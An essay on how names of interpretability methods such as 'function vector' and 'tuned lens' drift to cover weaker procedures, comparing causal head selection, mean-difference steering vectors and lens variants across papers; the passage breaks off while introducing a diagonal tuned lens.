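# How the names of interpretability methods come to cover weaker versions

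## What the name of an interpretability method promises

Interpretability methods are used to study what happens inside neural networks, and they have short names such as "function vector", "tuned lens" and "circuit". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the function vector as the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads (components of the model) selected with a causal test. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) cites that paper and uses the same name for an average of a model's final-layer activations over example prompts, but the procedure it describes has no causal test.

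Both vectors may be useful. But a reader who sees the name in the later paper will probably assume that the earlier paper's evidence applies to the later vector too. Whether it does depends on what the missing test was for, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how a language model works internally.

### Activations, heads and the residual stream

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most such models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. Training fixes the model's weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an input, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

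At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Todd and colleagues write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron, a block that works on each position separately. The term $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head, which moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that Todd and colleagues studied, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 in all.

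Because the stream is a sum, researchers can examine one head's contribution separately. They can also add a vector of their own for the later layers to process, which is called steering. The two "function vectors" are different objects because one is an average of the whole stream at the last layer, which combines the contributions of every head and every perceptron, while the other is a sum over only a few chosen heads.

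Much of this work concerns in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt and performs it with no change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". The prompt doesn't state that the task is to name a colour. If the model inferred this from the two examples, its activations should contain some trace of the task when it answers, and researchers look for that trace.

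### Reading and intervening

One way to look is to read. A researcher records activations, leaves the computation alone, and asks what they make it possible to predict, often with a probe: a small classifier that learns to read some property from them. The alternative is to intervene, which means changing an activation, letting the model finish its run and measuring what happens to the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express the size of that change as an indirect effect:

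$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

The input is $x$, the component under study is $z$, and $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct answer. The component would naturally take the value $z_1$, but the researcher sets it to $z_2$. When $z_2$ comes from running the model on a different input, the technique is called activation patching.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show why the difference matters. Suppose a probe can tell from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. This establishes that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. If forcing the activations to a new value changes the refusal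 rate, that supports the stronger claim that intervening on this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It still doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals). Joshi and colleagues draw on Judea Pearl's rule that evidence of association does not justify claims about intervention, and evidence from interventions does not justify claims about what would have happened in a particular case.

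Reading a network's activations can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a demonstration with BERT, an older language model, whose weights the researchers had randomised. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a simple probe on its activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than one would expect with an untrained network, presumably because traces of the words survive a pass through random weights. Interventions can also mislead, according to the same paper, because a network may contain several pathways that are each enough to produce a behaviour. Knocking out one of them can then change nothing, and researchers can arrive at incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

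### The parts of a method

Joshi and colleagues borrow two terms from statistics that help break a method into parts. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The *estimator* is the procedure that approximates it from data. Two more parts matter for following a name from paper to paper: the checks that support the result and the claim people usually draw from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats validation as a separate step, which comes after researchers have divided a network into components and guessed at what each one does.

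| Part | A probe for refusal | Patching one attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity aimed at | How well a layer's activations predict refusal | How much the head's output alters the probability of an answer |
| Procedure | Train a classifier on activations from labelled prompts and score it on new ones | Swap in the head's output from another run and measure the change |
| Checks | Train the same probe on a network with random weights | Repeat the swap with other heads and fresh prompts |
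| Usual claim | The model represents refusal at this layer | The head helps to produce the answer |

The claim in the patching column stays close to the measured quantity, but the claim in the probe column goes beyond it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this failure "estimand/claim mismatch", meaning that the quantity researchers measured is not the one their claim is about. A single paper can make this mistake with a method it invented, but the mismatch can also build up across papers. The people who introduce a method match the claim to the procedure and run the checks. Someone else later changes the procedure or leaves out a check, perhaps for a good reason (usually to save resources or keep things simple), but keeps the name, and the original claim along with it.

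### Name drift and its neighbours

Name drift occurs when people use a method's name for procedures that omit or replace a step the method's usual claim depends on. A weaker version is a procedure that supports a smaller claim than its name suggests, even if it performs well.

Weaker versions of a method can perform very well. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) openly defines function vectors as mean-difference vectors, meaning the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. Steering six models with these vectors, at the best layer and strength, produced correct past tenses between 82 and 98 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the vectors steer, but not evidence about which attention heads carry the task, because computing a mean difference doesn't involve examining any attention heads.

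Some researchers would not object to this. Joshi and colleagues describe a shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers judge methods by progress on measurable proxies and care less about explaining the model. On that view a vector that steers is good enough, and for someone who only wants to steer, that seems right. But if the same person then claims that the model itself uses the vector to pass the task along, they lack the evidence that the omitted step would have provided.

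Labeling an approximation as one is not name drift, though it can look like it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their average output on a task's prompts differs from their output on general text, which needs one pass through the model per prompt and no patching search. The paper presents this as an "alternative function vector extraction pipeline" and compares it with the original, so a reader knows which procedure produced which result. A method can also change without name drift if the step that matters stays in place. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes a separate function vector for each prompt, where Todd and colleagues averaged over many, but it still selects the heads causally. The claim that these particular heads carry the task is therefore still supported, and the name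 fits as well as it did before.

Then there are separate inventions that share a word, of which "task vector" is the best example. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on a task, that is, train it further, and subtract the old weights from the new ones:

$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Adding the task vector $\tau$ to a model's weights improves its performance on the task, and subtracting it worsens that performance. For example, subtracting a task vector for toxic comments from GPT-2 Large reduced the share of toxic text in the model's output from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent.

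The task vector of Hendel and colleagues is a hidden state, which exists only while the model runs. They give the model demonstrations followed by a dummy query, take the activation at the final arrow in an intermediate layer, and patch it into the same place in a run that contains only the real query. The model keeps around 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy it has with the demonstrations; without the patch it reaches only 10 to 20 per cent. Readers would not mistake this for an easier way to compute a difference of weights, and no claim about weights depends on it. Hendel and colleagues reused the term deliberately. In a footnote, they credit it to Ilharco and colleagues, mention a similar motivation and write that "we overload the term".

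The meaning of "function vector" has since changed again. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explicitly uses the term for both the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues and the function vectors of Todd and colleagues, and notes that extracting a task vector involves no search for causally important heads. This change does count as name drift, even though the paper states it openly, because the name now covers a procedure without the causal step. Stating the change protects people who read the paper closely, but perhaps not those who later see its results in someone else's summary.

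### Older forms of the worry

Psychologists call the underlying error the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and trace it to Thorndike (1904), in *An introduction to the theory of mental and social measurements*. Truman Kelley later added the converse, the "jangle fallacy", in which one thing is mistaken for two because it has different names. The example was "intelligence" and "achievement", according to *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*.

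The error can be large. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* examines two widely used tests that are both labelled "reading comprehension". In two earlier studies of average to very skilled readers, scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15. Squaring those correlations shows that the tests shared about 4 and 2 per cent of their variation. Someone who pooled findings from the two tests because of the shared label would mostly be combining measurements of different things.

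*Beyond redundancy* argues that psychologists have nonetheless paid less attention to jingle than to jangle, partly because standard statistical tools make redundant measures fairly easy to detect. Interpretability researchers can check a suspected jingle more easily than psychologists, who have to argue about constructs such as comprehension that no one can observe directly. Two procedures called "function vector" are both written down, and anyone with the model can run them side by side. Name drift also has a direction, which a jingle need not have, because the evidence comes from tests of the earlier procedure and the shared name leads readers to apply it to the later one.

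In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) list the overloading of technical terms among the field's bad habits. "Deconvolution" properly means reversing a convolution, a standard operation in signal processing. The term entered deep learning through a paper that did address deconvolution, then spread to any network that used transposed convolution, a different operation. "Generative model" once meant a model of how the inputs themselves are distributed, alone or jointly with their labels, and came to mean almost anything that produces realistic-looking data. The looser use hid the fact that some of the newer models could not fill in one part of the data given another. Lipton and Steinhardt worry that a field can conceal a lack of progress by applying the name of an unsolved task to an easier one. They also cite "reading comprehension", which was once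 a grand challenge of AI but had come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets.

They also say that these patterns don't make a paper bad or discredit the people who wrote it, and they give examples from their own work. Name drift likewise requires no bad faith and little or no carelessness. The vocabulary of interpretability is already loose. Joshi and colleagues observe that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can each refer to different estimands in different papers, and Sharkey and colleagues concede the same about "mechanistic".

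### Questions to put to a suspected case

Four questions bring out what has happened to a method whose name has travelled:

1. Which step changed?
2. Do the authors who changed it say so?
3. Do the results change?
4. Does the usual claim survive?

A careful reader can answer the questions about the step and its disclosure by comparing two descriptions of a method. But nobody knows whether the results change until someone runs both procedures on the same model and data.

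How well a simplified procedure scores doesn't determine whether it supports the original claim. It may score exactly as well as the original but provide no evidence about attention heads, if it skips the only step that tested them. Its scores may also be noticeably worse without undermining the claim, because it is a rougher estimate of the same quantity.

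## Function vectors: causally selected heads and mean activations

Todd and colleagues, who coined the term "function vector", began with a plain average much like some of the vectors that now share the name. They collected prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and averaged the residual stream at the last token. Then they added the average to a new prompt that held one word and no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, the model gave the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. The residual stream therefore seemed to encode the task, but the average couldn't show which components had put it there. They developed the function vector while trying to find those components.

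### The causal procedure

The procedure starts from a set of prompts $P_t$ for each task $t$. Each prompt contains several pairs of inputs and outputs followed by a query, and Todd and colleagues keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. For every attention head they average the output at the last token, where $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$:

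$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then make a second set of prompts that pair each input with a random output. An antonym prompt might now pair "hot" with "small" and "big" with "young". The pairs no longer follow a rule, so the model has much less evidence of which task is intended, though it can still guess some tasks. GPT-J gets 39.1 per cent of queries right on these shuffled prompts, averaged over six tasks.

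The causal test comes next. While the model processes a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, the researchers replace one head's output with that head's average from the intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. This is the indirect effect introduced earlier, applied to a single head, with the subtraction ordered so that a helpful head scores above zero. A high score means that the head's average output gives the model something useful that the shuffled prompt lacks.

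Todd and colleagues average each head's score over prompts and then over tasks. They call the result the average indirect effect and keep the heads with the highest values: ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Because the ranking averages over tasks, every task shares one set of heads, $\mathcal{A}$, and only the outputs differ. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

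$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The function vector is added to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, at a single layer about a third of the way through the model. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 5.5 per cent of queries correctly. Adding the plain layer average raised this to 9.5 per cent, and adding the function vector raised it to 57.5 per cent. On shuffled prompts the gap was smaller, with 79.5 per cent for the layer average and 90.8 per cent for the function vector. All these figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten good examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J continued with an antonym 0.3 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7 per cent of the time with it.

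Different steps support the two parts of the usual claim about function vectors. Adding the vector to new prompts shows that it can trigger the task. The patching test on shuffled prompts shows that particular heads carry information the model can use to get the answer, which is the basis for saying that a small number of heads transport a compact representation of the task.

### Swapping the whole hidden state

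Hendel and colleagues, working at about the same time, swapped whole hidden states and didn't look for heads at all. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write both interventions as one formula:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v_t$$

A function vector is added to what the stream already holds, since $\alpha$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is normally 1. A task vector has an $\alpha$ of 0, so it replaces everything the model had computed at that position. The model can still answer because attention heads in later layers can retrieve the query word from its own position.

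The swap can also be written as an addition. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, define the vector of Hendel and colleagues as $h^{\mathrm{ICL}}_\ell - h_\ell$, the hidden state from a prompt with examples minus the hidden state of the query alone. Adding that to the query's hidden state gives

$$h_\ell + (h^{\mathrm{ICL}}_\ell - h_\ell) = h^{\mathrm{ICL}}_\ell$$

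which is the swap again. A mean-difference vector is much the same thing with averages in place of single prompts, at least when the prompts on the minus side contain no examples. By construction, then, it is a closer relative of the task vector than of the function vector.

### A toy example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and only three attention heads write to it. On prompts without examples, all three heads output zero. On prompts that demonstrate a task, they behave as follows:

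| Head | Output with examples | Raises the probability of the right answer when patched |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | Yes |
| B | (0, 3) | No |
| C | (1, 0) | Yes |

The causal procedure keeps A and C, and the function vector is (2, 0) + (1, 0) = (3, 0). The mean difference includes all three heads, so it is (3, 3). The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, is

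$$\frac{3 \cdot 3 + 0 \cdot 3}{3 \cdot \sqrt{18}} \approx 0.71$$

Head B might respond to the layout of the prompt, since a list of pairs looks different from a lone word. If later layers ignore the second dimension, (3, 0) and (3, 3) will steer equally well, so accuracy tests can't distinguish them. If later layers do use it, the mean difference (3, 3) may steer worse than (3, 0). It may also steer better, because B could matter in combination with other heads even though patching it alone does nothing. In each case, the vector (3, 3) doesn't show which heads contributed to it, since a single head writing (3, 3) would have produced the same difference.

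The example also shows that the mean difference depends heavily on which prompts are subtracted. Suppose those prompts contain shuffled examples instead of no examples. Wrong pairs have the same layout as right ones, so B outputs (0, 3) on both and the subtraction removes its contribution. If A and C stay at zero on shuffled prompts, the mean difference becomes (3, 0), identical to the function vector. But this match isn't guaranteed. If a head's output depends on whether the pairs are correct but doesn't affect the answer, it would still contribute to the mean difference, and only an intervention would show that it has no effect.

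### One preprint in two versions

The steerability preprint by Nadaf exists in two versions that differ on this point. The version of April 2026 attributes mean-difference extraction to Todd and colleagues, which is a mistake about where the method comes from. The May version corrects it. It credits the method to contrastive activation addition, a technique for steering with mean-difference vectors. It also describes the vectors of Todd and colleagues accurately, as the product of a causal analysis of attention heads. Yet the name stays, and the formula for a function vector reads

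$$\mathrm{FV}_{t,k,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{(\mathrm{pos})}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{(\mathrm{neg})}\big]$$

for task $t$, prompt template $k$ and layer $\ell$.

The negative prompts also changed, from 15 incorrect demonstrations in April to 15 prompts with no demonstrations in May. The toy example suggests that these can give different vectors, because one choice cancels the traces of the prompt's layout and the other leaves them in. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which description matches the code.

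Steering accuracy may not show whether two vectors are the same. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types had a positive effect on average and none clearly beat the others, but the vectors often pointed in different directions. A researcher could therefore change the prompts and get a noticeably different vector with little change in steering accuracy.

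The methods section of the May version makes clear exactly what Nadaf computed, and the correction took only about a month. The name still matters, however, because Nadaf presents the results as extending two earlier findings about function vectors. Todd and colleagues observed which words a function vector favours, and Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors vary in reliability across 36 models. Both findings concern sums of causally selected heads, so Nadaf's results extend them only if mean-difference vectors behave in the same way. Otherwise, the results are new findings about a different kind of vector, which would still be interesting.

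### Other papers that use the name

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* also applies the name to task vectors, and it computes both kinds. It tests GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on finding the negating word in a sentence and on determining how much of the sentence that word affects. With vectors added or swapped in at the best layers, GPT-J reached about 90 per cent accuracy on the first task and Qwen3-4B about 80 per cent. Accuracy on the second task ranged from 0 to 50 per cent.

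The paper concludes that function vectors for the scope of a negation are hard to extract. But task vectors did better on scope than head-based vectors in both models. Task vectors had the most effect in late layers, and head-based vectors in middle layers. One explanation the paper offers is that swapping in a vector can overwrite what earlier layers have computed, while adding one can't. If that is right, some of the difference comes from how the researchers inserted the vectors rather than how they extracted them.

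Yang and colleagues also use "task vector" as an umbrella term, but they label each procedure separately. They call the hidden-state difference the "vanilla" task vector, a sum over selected heads a "function vector", and a vector they train directly a "learned" task vector. These labels make it hard to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* keeps the causal selection, and its main results depend on the selected heads. The paper restricts the final token's attention to one example at a time and extracts a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matches the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The paper then mixes ambiguous examples, which fit more than one rule, with examples that fit only the intended rule, and finds that the selected heads attend more to the unambiguous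 ones. Even this paper is a little imprecise about the history, since it cites both Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues for locating the heads, although Hendel and colleagues swapped whole hidden states.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) changes the selection rule but keeps an intervention. Wang first looks for heads whose outputs directly favour or disfavour the correct label in a way that depends on the examples' labels, then patches each head's direct contribution to the answer and measures the effect. He calls these "candidate" function-vector heads in the text but leaves out "candidate" in the title. Since each head has passed a causal test, claims about what the heads do remain well supported, even if Todd and colleagues might not have selected the same ones.

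### Whether the choice of heads matters

Wang's results also give a reason to expect that it does. In three Pythia models, on two artificial two-label tasks, some heads supported the correct label ("writers") and others worked against it ("cancellers"). Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In the smallest model, on one of the tasks, removing the writers reduced the model's preference for the correct label by 0.25 nats (a unit of log-probability), removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. An average of the whole stream includes both groups, while a ranking that keeps the heads with the highest positive effects would leave out the cancellers.

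The same heads can also help on one task and hurt on another. One group acted as cancellers on one of the rule tasks but supported correct answers on antonyms. This raises a doubt about the original procedure's averaging over tasks, because such heads can end up with unremarkable scores.

In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) independently varied how they selected the heads and how they inserted the vector. They used three models of three to eight billion parameters and prompts that state the task as an instruction ("Find the antonym") instead of demonstrating it. They selected heads with either the original patching test or layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction backwards through the network and gives each component a share of the credit. They inserted the vector either as a single sum at one layer or by putting each head's average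 output back where that head normally writes.

Both alternatives improved accuracy, measured on a scale where 1 means every answer is right. Relevance propagation scored up to 0.194 higher than the patching test, and returning the outputs to their own places scored up to 0.156 higher than the single sum. Relevance propagation was also about 500 times faster, because it needs one run forwards and one backwards, while the patching test needs a separate run for every head on every prompt. However, it requires researchers to mark by hand which words of each instruction define the task.

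The two methods selected mostly different heads. When Pham and colleagues used one set of heads for all tasks, only relevance propagation gave useful vectors for capitalisation and translation. Its advantage disappeared when they chose a separate set for each task. This suggests that the patching test did worse mainly because of the averaging over tasks, and that the test itself is sound.

Pham and colleagues describe the vectors from relevance propagation as more faithful, meaning truer to what the model does, but their evidence is steering accuracy. If mostly different sets of heads can steer about equally well, steering accuracy doesn't show which set the model relies on when it follows an instruction. The patching test has a similar problem. It shows that a head's output is enough to raise the probability of an answer in a damaged prompt, but not that the intact model would fail without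 that head. Patching does at least test heads one at a time, while a backward pass only estimates their importance.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* gives a comparison with demonstration prompts. Its pipeline ranks heads by how far their outputs depart from a general-text baseline. It can also build the vector from those departures by subtracting the baseline from the actual output, whereas Todd and colleagues sum the outputs unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Gemma-2-2B on prompts without examples, for three of the four combinations of head ranking and vector construction.

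| Task | Heads shared, of 10 | Causal heads, plain sum | Mean-field heads, plain sum | Causal heads, departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 | 57 | 79 | 82 |
| Country to capital | 2–3 | 91 | 1 | 91 |
| Past tense | 3 | 47 | 96 | 87 |
| Country to language | 2 | 27 | 40 | 40 |
| Country to currency | 2–3 | 7 | 0 | 38 |
| English to French | 2 | 0 | 38 | 10 |

No selection method is best overall, but the choice can determine whether a vector works at all. On the capitals task, the causal heads produce almost the full effect and the mean-field heads produce none, while for French translation the ranking reverses. The last column shows that subtracting a baseline helped the causally selected heads on five tasks and made no difference on the sixth, but didn't help the mean-field heads on any. The subtraction may therefore be part of why mean differences are effective, and researchers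 could add it to the original procedure while keeping the causal test.

The two methods differ much less on GPT-J, one of the models in the original paper. They share four to seven of their ten heads, and their vectors are equally accurate on every task. Anyone who checked the substitution only on GPT-J would have concluded that it was harmless.

A smaller experiment compared head averaging with hidden states on month arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B was given pairs of months, such as March and June, and had to infer how far to count. The experimenters extracted vectors for the twelve possible shifts, once from causally selected heads and once from the hidden state. They scored the vectors from +1, when the model always counted the right distance, to −1, when it always named a neighbour of the month in the query. The head-based vectors averaged +0.35 when the examples were drawn from all twelve months.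 The hidden-state vectors scored below zero on every set of months, so only head averaging produced vectors that did the intended task.

The same experiment exposed a weakness in head averaging. When the examples used only four different months, the head-based vectors fell to −0.70 for January to April and −0.94 for September to December. They had come to encode the task "name a neighbouring month". Yet the weakest of them still raised accuracy from 8 to 26 per cent, because a neighbouring month is the right answer when the shift is one or eleven. The model itself inferred the correct rule from the same examples. The results come from one model and one family of tasks, but they show that a vector built from causally selected heads can improve accuracy when added and still encode a different task from the one in its label.

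### The original claim across many models

Da Silva and colleagues ran the broadest test of the original procedure, trying function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 11 tasks. They measured how often each method recovered a given share of the accuracy the model reaches with five examples in its prompt.

| Method | At least half recovered | At least 90 per cent recovered |
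|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of cases | 20% of cases |
| Function vectors, after a search over settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Each case is one model on one task, scored at its best layer. The search varied the number of heads and the strength of the vector. So a researcher who applies the published recipe to a new model should not expect it to work as well as it did on GPT-J, even if they keep the causal step.

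When the task was naming capitals, the function vector for Mistral-v0.3 7B had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half the heads in the model. Translation out of English generally needed more heads than translation into English. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the information a model needs for in-context learning is not always in a small set of heads, which counts against the usual claim for some models and tasks. They could discover this only because they ranked the heads and varied how many to keep.

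The comparison also shows that instruction tuning affects the two kinds of vector differently. Function vectors worked better on average after tuning, particularly where the base model did poorly, but task vectors worked worse. A summary that put both under one name could wrongly report that instruction tuning had little effect.

### How well mean differences steer

Mean differences can still work well as steering vectors. Nadaf tested them on 12 tasks, with eight prompt templates per task, in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Accuracy on plurals ranged from 84.5 to 100 per cent. Averaged over tasks, steering raised accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model, and it almost never lowered the average accuracy on a task. The vectors also worked on prompts worded differently from the ones they came from. On the Gemma models, plural vectors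 from one template scored above 99 per cent on the others.

Comparing these figures with the much lower 57.5 per cent that Todd and colleagues reported for GPT-J means little, because the two experiments differ in many ways. Nadaf's models are newer. He also reports the best result over all layers and a range of strengths, whereas Todd and colleagues fixed the layer for their main result. Most importantly, each of his templates contains a word that reveals the task, as in "The opposite of X is". The prompts without examples that Todd and colleagues used contain little besides the query word, so their vector had to supply the whole task. Nadaf's vectors worked best where the unsteered model already did well, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87, and he infers that they redirect abilities the model already has.

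Success also varied by task and model. A vector for naming the category a word belongs to scored 8.5 per cent on the base Llama model and 90.2 per cent on the base Gemma model. A vector for capitalising words worked moderately to well on Llama and Gemma but hardly at all on Mistral. Good averages can also hide failures on individual prompts. Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors often had the opposite of the intended effect on particular examples, and Nadaf acknowledges that his averages don't rule this out.

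A fair comparison would give both procedures the same models, prompts and search over settings. Yang and colleagues come fairly close, though they use single-prompt differences instead of averages. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the difference derived from Hendel and colleagues, the head-based function vector, and a vector they trained by gradient descent to make the correct answer as likely as possible. They criticise the difference because it is less accurate and depends heavily on the layer, and the function vector because it depends on a good choice of heads. The trained vector beat both at every layer and worked even in late layers, where the other two had largely stopped having an effect.

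The trained vector is the obvious choice for steering. However high its accuracy, though, it is weak evidence about in-context learning, because training can produce any vector that gives the right answers, whether or not the model ever forms such a vector when it reads examples. As evidence, mean differences fall between the trained vector and the function vector. They come from activations that the model does produce when it reads examples, but without an intervention nobody knows which parts of those activations the model uses.

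### A new selection rule with a new name

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, also replaced the causal selection, but they called the resulting vectors "concept vectors" rather than function vectors. They wanted heads that represent a concept, such as "opposite of", in the same way across prompt formats. They wrote prompts for seven concepts in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts and scored it by how well the similarity between outputs tracked whether the prompts shared a concept. They then summed the outputs of the top heads to get the concept vectors. They also computed function vectors using the causal test, but a footnote says they averaged the causal scores over all three formats, whereas Todd and colleagues had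 used only open questions in English.

The two rules picked almost entirely different heads. Their top five heads didn't overlap in any of the four models, and their top 100 in Llama 3.1 70B had six in common. For the same concept, the function vector extracted from open questions was nearly at right angles to the one extracted from multiple-choice questions. This doesn't contradict the finding of Todd and colleagues that function vectors work in unfamiliar prompts, because they extracted a vector from one format and tried it in others, while Opiełka and colleagues compared vectors extracted from different formats.

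One of their prompts mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". A function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from the same three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points. Overall, though, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and they had very little effect in prompts without examples.

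Opiełka and colleagues gave their two kinds of vector separate names, which let them report clearly that the heads with the strongest causal effect on in-context learning are largely different from those that represent a concept consistently across formats. If they had called both kinds "function vectors", the claim that function vectors change with the prompt's format would have been true of one kind and mostly false of the other.

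## The tuned lens: full translators and diagonal ones

In his steerability paper, Nadaf found that mean-difference vectors steer well, then asked whether the right answers can also be read from the model's activations. One tool he used for this is called a "tuned lens", the second borrowed name in the paper. It differs from the original tuned lens in both the map it learns and the target it learns from. The original was developed to fix problems with a simpler tool, the logit lens.

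### Reading a prediction early

A language model ends with a fixed step that turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The matrix used in this step is called the unembedding, $W_U$. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried applying the same step to the middle layers:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

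LayerNorm is a standard rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding. The formula leaves out whatever the remaining layers would add. On the largest GPT-2, the readings tended to go from nonsense to words of roughly the right kind, and then to good guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and in later layers the guess settled on "oregressive".

The post calls this a partial view and explains that a model could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes. No information would be lost, but the unembedding would produce gibberish from the middle layers because it only works with the final layer's coordinates.

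In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens fails on several models. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. The lens was also biased towards certain words. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution over words differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, whereas a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

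### The original translators

Belrose and colleagues made two changes. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so they gave each layer a learned constant, $b_\ell$, to stand in for it. They also gave each layer a learned matrix, $A_\ell$, to convert its activations into the final layer's coordinates:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

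The pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ is called a translator. With the model itself frozen, they trained each translator to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{final}} \,\|\, p_\ell\big)\big]$$

where $p_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the model's final prediction and $p_\ell$ is the prediction decoded from layer $\ell$. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The target is the model's own prediction, not the true next word, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts that the model doesn't know. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens.

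The decoded predictions fitted real text better than those of the logit lens on every model family Belrose and colleagues tried, and they were much less biased. But a trained decoder can use patterns that the model doesn't, so the researchers also ran an intervention at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's activations. The two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. This is the evidence for the usual claim that a tuned lens reads off the prediction a model is forming, and does so with features the model also uses.

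The definition has been stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, gives the same affine map (a matrix plus a constant) and the same loss.

### What a diagonal map cannot correct

Nadaf's lens multiplies each coordinate by its own number and adds another:

$$\hat h_\ell = s_\ell \odot h_\ell + b_\ell$$

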